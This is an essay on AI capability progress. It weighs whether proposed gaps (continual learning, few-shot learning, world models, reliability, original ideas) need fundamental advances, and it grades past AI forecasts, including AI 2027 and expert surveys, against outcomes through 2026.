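Developers began training models to reason at length in 2024. We can check whether a bigger pretrained network would have given the same improvement, because OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss (lower is better) in November 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared that record with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

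| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but the two reasoning models scored higher than GPT-4o, o1 by 15.5 points and o3 by 22. GPT-4.5, a larger network that was much better at predicting text, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. By the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the reasoning training behind o3 added more than four doublings, and the extra scale behind GPT-4.5 added two.

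Other data fit this picture. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after that stage and from reasoning. However, the amount of test text was small, and changes in how models split text into fragments may have distorted the results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of progress, checked which best predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

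Someone applying the definition of a fundamental addition in 2023 would therefore have had to count reasoning training as one. One could object that reinforcement learning was decades old, that people already prompted models to reason step by step, and that reasoning training added a new training stage rather than a new architecture. But it still supplied something that GPT-4.5's extra scale did not. It also came from the same companies, ran on the same chips and spread through the industry within about a year. So a forecaster can believe that AI needs another fundamental addition and still expect powerful AI soon, though one quick success is weak evidence of how long the next will take.

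Pretraining still works. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that training a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation would have tied up about 800,000 chips for months, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Reasoning training could improve models with less computation. OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was huge.

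### Better algorithms or more computing power

More broadly, Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more than added computing power to recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is under a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed if OpenAI had kept making each generation 100 times bigger.

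Kaplan was responding to a proposal for common limits on AI companies, including his own, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. But OpenAI's figures support his main point. They weaken the idea that developers can reach powerful AI just by buying more chips and running the same programs on them. They don't show that AI needs a new foundation, because the improvements that mattered so much were refinements and training stages for the same kind of network.

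Chips still matter, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. We also can't infer from the past contribution of algorithms whether a particular ability will appear. For example, a network can become far more efficient every year without becoming able to remember what it learns on the job.

### Continual learning and long-term memory

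Developers freeze a model's numerical weights once training ends. Anything it learns during a job stays in its context, the text it can take into account at one time, and is lost when the job ends. Developers could train it further on each day's experience, but adjusting the weights to fit new material tends to damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that he thought AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents didn't remember earlier work. As Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Karpathy tried new coding agents that December and compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. The new agents wrote much better code, but they still didn't remember last week's work unless someone had saved it for them. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further and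 considers language models a dead end because they learn from what people have written instead of from the results of their own actions. Supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that general methods that use more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks learning from human text is closer to building on human knowledge.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most systematic measurement. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide thinking into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The tests are adapted from ones that psychologists give people, and anyone can mark the answers by hand.

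| Ability, out of 10% | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

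The memory tasks are easy for people. One is to recall an address someone mentioned earlier in the day, and another is to format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed that week. Both models scored zero on all of them.

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. A straight-line forecast that it will reach 100% in early 2029 would be nearly worthless, because the mathematics score is already at its maximum and the score for storing memories hasn't improved at all.

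Averaging also hides how much damage one missing ability can do. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a geometric mean, which falls sharply if any part is close to zero. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8%, while the geometric mean is 1.9% (with a tiny number in place of the zero). Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a high score for speed can make up for having no memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, which they describe as a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

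Whether the lack of continual learning blocks powerful AI depends on how good the workarounds are. Developers give models very long contexts, let them keep notes, and give them search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these inefficient substitutes that fail on tasks needing weeks of accumulated experience. Amodei argued in early 2026 that what models learn in training, combined with what they can pick up from a long context, might be enough.

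The newest evidence suggests that the workarounds can succeed on tasks lasting days. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games that AI has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Most of its failures in the first setup therefore came from how the software managed its memory, and fixing them required no change to the model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and spent eight days coordinating more than 1,000 copies of itself to produce an operating system that boots on a laptop.

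But when agents build a program from scratch, its whole history is in the files, where the next agent can read it. Much of what an experienced employee knows was never written down, such as which customer always disputes the bill or why the team gave up on an earlier design. AI companies can train some of this experience into the next model every few months, which is a slow kind of continual learning. But a single model shared by everyone can't learn each workplace's habits.

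Of the proposed gaps, this one still has the strongest case for jobs that last years, but closing it probably doesn't require a new foundation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small module whose values keep changing with experience while the main network stays fixed. That would count as a new training stage or a modest change to the architecture.

### Learning from few examples

Language models are trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, yet people still learn some skills from far fewer examples. A teenager, for instance, can learn to drive in tens of hours. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person.

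One reply is that pretraining corresponds to evolution, which prepares people before birth, so we should compare how fast a person and an already trained model learn something new. Sutskever thinks this argument holds for vision and movement but is weaker for mathematics and programming, which people learn quickly even though evolution had no chance to prepare them. He therefore suspects that people have a better learning method than models do.

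François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this kind of learning. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares turning into another, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new pattern. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in the results announced on 4 December, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The winning system used openly available AI and had no internet access, according to the winner's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

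The ARC-AGI-3 games, released in March 2026, are harder because the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Scores still depend heavily on the software around the model.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

GPT-6 Astra also finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's tests. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn quickly in unfamiliar situations, because the number of actions directly measures how much experience a player needs.

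However, the games are small, run in turns and rely only on basic ideas such as objects and counting. Developers have also had years to practise on earlier ARC puzzles. A new employee, by contrast, has to learn from vague feedback that may arrive months after a mistake. The results are also consistent with Sutskever's point about the total amount of data, because the models needed enormous training before they could learn a game in a few dozen moves. But the amount of training data won't matter for most milestones. A company that wants AI to do accounting will hardly care how much text the AI was trained on, as long as enough text exists and the company can afford the system.

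### World models and physical grounding

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its actions. LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company that builds world models, argues that text describes too little of the physical world to produce a good one. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. He wants systems to learn from video by predicting what will happen in broad terms rather than predicting every pixel.

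*Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* adds that AI can't yet learn from video nearly as well as language models learn from text, despite years of work. According to this argument, scaling can't be the solution because neither computing power nor data is in short supply. The low vision scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests lend this argument some support. GPT-5 earned no points for visual reasoning, which includes imagining how an object looks when turned or folded.

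Language models do form some kinds of world model, though. When GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote the mechanics down as logical rules, invented a shorthand to track the game, and used both to plan. It could hardly have used fewer actions than the median player if it couldn't predict the results of its moves. This disproves the general claim that a system trained mostly on text can't build a working model of an environment it has never seen, although kitchens and building sites are much harder to model than a game with a few rules.

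Robots provide a better test of physical understanding. In the RoboDojo benchmark, an AI uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and did better than most systems built specifically for robots. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists tasks the model carried out with real robots, including solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap, and quotes Anthropic as saying that the model improved even at tasks it had never explicitly trained on. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

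None of these results is close to a human worker's performance. A success rate of 96% means one failure in every 25 attempts, and Fable 5.2 still lost more than a third of the available marks in a simulation. But one score more than doubled between two versions of the same model, which suggests the method hasn't reached its limit. LeCun may still be right that his approach would reach human performance faster. Whether today's methods can handle manual work matters much less for milestones that exclude it, such as the expert panel's definition of AGI.

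### Reliable reasoning outside the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples. He says a network learns patterns that hold for typical cases but doesn't represent the underlying rule, so it can't reliably apply the rule to unusual cases. He recommends hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

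In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a purely symbolic program. It has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the previous year's best neural system, the two systems together scored 31.53%. Case and Danger don't want to go back to purely symbolic AI, and the 2026 winners' scores of 85% and above suggest that it couldn't compete. But their result supports Marcus's idea that symbolic and neural approaches make up for each other's weaknesses.

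Today's agents are already hybrids in a sense, because they write programs, run them and read the output. In mathematics, they can also have a computer check every step of a proof. A defender of present methods would say that these tools supply the symbolic part, so nobody needs to redesign the network. Marcus could fairly reply that this concedes his point about networks on their own.

Tools help most where something can check the answer. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test of whether models invent facts, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. An engineer who could monitor a run could usually launch one too, so the agents' skill at one task doesn't carry over to a related one as we would expect a person's to.

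The rough estimates of time horizons at OpenAI also give some support to Marcus's view, since only the 50% horizon grew much between March and October. This would be good evidence if it continued through several generations of models, but so far it comes from one company over seven months. On METR's standard tests, the two horizons have grown at about the same rate, as we would expect if reliability improves along with other capabilities.

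### Original ideas

In 2026 mathematics provided an unusually clean test of the common objection that language models only rearrange what people have already written, because an open problem has no published answer to copy and a computer can check the proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI published a proof that the speeds they describe can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Because the origin of the main idea is disputed, this result is weaker evidence of originality than the other two.

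The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much better evidence. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and many results in computer science relied on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. The model couldn't have copied the algorithm from the literature, which mostly assumed that no such algorithm existed.

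In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the ideas came from both of them. He later said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The first version of the computer-checked proof was 17.4 million lines long. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines (thezvi, *AI #196*).

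Few experts expected this so soon. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was solved a year later.

These results refute the claim that systems built with today's methods can't produce new ideas, at least in mathematics. The agents couldn't have just tried everything, though the organisers of the ARC Prize describe the year's achievement as working exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. There are too many possible proofs for any computer to search blindly, so an agent has to judge which steps are worth taking.

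Having many agents does make a low success rate tolerable. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before publishing hundreds of manuscripts in October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. That record would be exceptional for a mathematician working on famous open problems, but a hospital couldn't use a system that was right 9% of the time and had no proof checker.

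In all three cases, people also chose the problem long before the AI started. Finding a question worth ten years of a field's attention is a different skill from answering it. For most questions in biology, economics or management, no computer can confirm that the answer is right. thezvi also credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics, but those were also precisely stated. As a harder test, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew around 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity.

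The evidence from AI research is similar. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarising METR's view that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models. The next ARC test, planned for early 2027, will focus on what its organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applications of known ones.

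### What would settle each question

In the table, a gap counts as confirmed if closing it turns out to need a fundamental addition, and as refuted if today's methods close it with refinements and more computing power. To judge the gaps in continual learning and reliability, we need long records of ordinary work, which companies have barely begun to publish. A single very good or bad test score wouldn't be enough.

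| Proposed gap | Would confirm it | Would refute it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Over several model generations, agents stop improving at a job after a few weeks, however good their notes | A frozen model with stored notes does a job as well as an employee with a year's experience there | Open. Workarounds succeed for about a week, and nobody has shown that they last for years |
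| Learning from few examples | Models fail at each new kind of work until developers train them on many similar cases | Models learn unfamiliar jobs from about as much instruction as people need | Largely refuted for puzzles and small games, open for jobs |
| World models and physical grounding | Language-based models stop improving at robotics while systems trained in another way pull ahead | A general model controls robots in unfamiliar homes and workplaces about as reliably as a person | Weakening. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score, but still falls well short of people |
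| Reliable reasoning outside the training data | The 50% horizon on real work keeps growing while the 80% horizon stays flat | The 80% and 95% horizons on real work grow as fast as the 50% horizon | Open. Standard tests show steady gains, while OpenAI's real tasks suggest little progress in reliability |
| Original ideas | Models keep solving problems that people set, but several generations fail to propose a question or theory that experts adopt | A field reorganises its work around a question or theory that came from AI | Refuted for solving stated problems in mathematics, open for choosing problems and for fields without a proof checker |

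## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast of powerful AI in 2035, but people who make such forecasts have usually also predicted things due sooner, such as test scores, company revenue and effects on jobs. Their mistakes on those predictions give some idea of how to correct their longer forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast before its event

The simplest check uses intermediate predictions. Someone who expects AI to do all coding by 2029 should also expect certain scores on coding tests in 2027, and can find out two years early that they were wrong. They have to write down the expected scores beforehand, because people easily convince themselves they expected whatever happened.

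If the forecasts include probabilities, we can check calibration too. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In a survey that closed in January 2025, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI reports that all three ratings went up. The median forecaster's score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

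Three questions are far too few to judge anyone on, and larger sets take years to produce results. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that only 69 of the 111 AI questions it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had clear answers after four years. Counting hits is quicker, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the forecasts were. In the annual State of AI Report (2026), 33 of 69 year-ahead forecasts (48%) were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

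For a forecast that describes a whole sequence of events, we can measure pace:

pace = time the forecast allowed for a step / time the step took

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion two months later, by June. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), OpenAI's valuation had reached that figure by October, six months after publication. On this measure, events moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

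### Who underestimated test scores

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters and the public did. Things company leaders said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

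| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
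| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts are within the ranges he gave, and the other two were much too low. He thinks this was partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. A forecaster at Redwood Research made a similar mistake, expecting progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the forecaster now expects it to be considerably faster.

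Todd's other mistake was to treat percentage points as equal steps. If ability grows at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% on a test takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%, so progress can be fast even when early scores rise by only a few points. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

The experts on the panel did worse than Todd on programming. In late 2025 their median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Because each problem is worth almost seven points, the five-year error in the forecast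 is less precise than it looks.

But a study the institute released in September 2025 found that both domain experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on three other well-known tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). One badly chosen test is unlikely to explain underestimates in mathematics, general knowledge, reading and programming.

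### A group that got the scores about right

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey that included OpenAI's risk ratings. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project jointly reviewed the answers a year later.

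| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
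| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good overall but far off on hacking. Judging by the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI suspects that many didn't extend the existing trend and expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. Forecasters correctly expected companies to train hard for SWE-bench, which is partly why they overestimated its scores.

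This group forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was higher than the 32% Todd forecast about eight months later for the end of 2026. So people who followed AI closely and expected fast progress did not generally guess too low, at least when forecasting one year ahead. The usual underestimates come mostly from superforecasters, the public and experts who pay less attention to the trend lines.

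This group's accuracy on the tests is not a good reason to prefer its date for HLMI to a later one. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, naively, good test forecasts from people with a median of 2030 suggest that the world is roughly on track for 2030. But it also reports that people with dates after 2030 forecast about as well as people with earlier ones, which is a strong reason to doubt that inference. Epoch AI found that the people with later dates did a little better, though the difference could easily be chance.

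### The forecast for mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, 21 months after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

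The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was less wrong, but its experts disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040. Sarma and colleagues point out that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. It does help us compare forecasters. If one person gave the event a 50% chance by 2027 and another gave it 10%, the result should raise our odds favouring the first forecaster over the second fivefold. We shouldn't count the FrontierMath result as a separate surprise of the same size, because both results come from the same rapid growth in mathematical ability.

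Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Journals can take years to publish a long proof, and people guided some of the 2026 work, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the mathematical progress could still lose points.

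Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small, but a computer can check a proof, which it can't do for most other kinds of insight. AI researchers have done much better at forecasting less exotic questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the speed of progress "just right".

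### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough predictions with specific dates for the AI Futures Project to grade its own work. In February 2026, the group estimated that progress on the numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule.

The forecasts' accuracy varied a lot by measure. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the project's original graph, which contained an error.

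The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. To convert a pace into a date, it stretches the time between the scenario's start in April 2025 and the arrival of an Automated Coder at the beginning of 2027:

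new date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

A pace of 75% gives a date of summer 2027. The date is March 2027 at 90%, October 2027 at 70%, and March 2028 at 60%.

The rise from 65% to about 80% suggests a large acceleration, but part of it comes from changes in how the project graded the predictions. Between the two estimates, the project dropped the oldest predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and changed how it estimated uplift. Nine months at 65% cover 5.9 months of the scenario, and sixteen months at 80% cover 12.8. If the two figures measured the same thing, the first seven months of 2026 would therefore have covered almost seven months of the scenario.

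Uplift is also an awkward measure because the estimate of its starting point can change. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that an extremely low pace of 17% came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping in April 2025. With a lower starting point, uplift can be behind schedule even if it has grown as fast as predicted.

The clearest miss concerns China. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a high priority, but the forecasting project had seen no sign of this by August. Its estimate of how far China would lag was much better, at about six months compared with roughly seven on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scenario put the leading US company three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors, but in early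 2026 the project judged the real lead to be no more than two months. The project called its forecast of public attention its biggest error among the numerical measures.

A pace figure doesn't properly capture any of this, because it can account for a test score that arrives late but not for a government decision that never happens. The scenario's technical measures could stay at 80% even if its story about a race between states were completely wrong.

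A pace figure also can't confirm the scenario's central claim that AI research speeds up sharply once AI does the coding, because everything graded so far comes from before that point. Using the figure to adjust later dates assumes that later steps will be late by the same proportion, although a chip shortage could delay them much more and a strong feedback loop could make up the lost time. In February the project calculated that a steady 65% pace would put the step from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

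Todd adds that *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely single path, and that their median dates were later. Stretching the scenario's dates therefore doesn't produce a median forecast. Kokotajlo brought his Automated Coder date forward by only one month because of the result. That caution seems about right, because the forecasters graded themselves and have already changed the grading scale once.

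*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a similar forecast, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, three were on track, two were open and two were too early to grade. The eighth, that openly available models would fade, was a clear miss.

### Arrival dates that stay the same distance away

Forecasts of human-level AI have a long record of the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon. The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, told their funder to expect "a significant advance" on problems such as machine language use and creativity. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* notes that they thought ten people could make this advance in two months. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined decades of dated predictions and found that people tended to put human-level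 AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. A date in that range is soon enough to seem important but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can describe yet, and few people will remember the prediction when it fails.

A date that recedes like this moves one year later with each passing year. Some researchers' dates have moved faster. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that people who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey put HLMI in 2062, but when asked again in 2019, they put it in 2076.

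The later surveys did not fit this pattern. The median date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier by the end of 2024. If people had just kept repeating "in twenty years", the date would have moved later with each survey. However, the latest survey put HLMI 18 years away, which is within Armstrong and Sotala's range. If the next few surveys also put it 18 years away, the old explanation will look plausible again.

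Careful models can also fail because of a single bad input. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked back at Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, and a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes his conclusion that both were close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while 200% makes them 243 times as efficient. That error alone was enough to make the predicted arrival date much too late.

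Company leaders have erred in the other direction, predicting advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had graded five prominent predictions by September. Only one came true, that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

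This record looks much worse than the one Todd describes, partly because the website selects the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts each as missed once its deadline passes, whether the event comes three months or thirty years late. Todd instead estimates the delay, expecting events to take roughly one to three times as long as predicted. In early 2026, company leaders expected AGI in one to four years. Multiplying the one year by one and the four years by three gives a range of 2027 to 2038. Todd's rule was about six-month predictions, so applying it to predictions of several years is a large extrapolation, but it is better than either accepting the leaders' dates or ignoring them.

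### Jobs, growth and revenue

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than people and radiologists would no longer be needed. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes his explanation of why this didn't happen. He said that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they kept their radiologists. He added that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to anyone, whereas most radiologists do much more.

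Both mistakes can occur in any occupation. AI that does one task well may increase demand for the whole service, and the remaining tasks may still need a person. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvements in AI were clearly right but asks where the growth and the job losses are.

Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on employment or output by now. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. For moderate progress, respondents expected extra economic growth of only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Even for rapid progress, only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4%.

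Economic figures have changed little so far, but this hardly tests these views, because someone who expects explosive growth in 2032 also expects little change in 2026. AI may already be affecting recruitment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with at most a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but 7% by late 2025. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some forecasters blamed AI for the low share, and others blamed the wider economy.

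Revenue is the exception, because even enthusiasts guessed too low. Many people in the AI Digest survey assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

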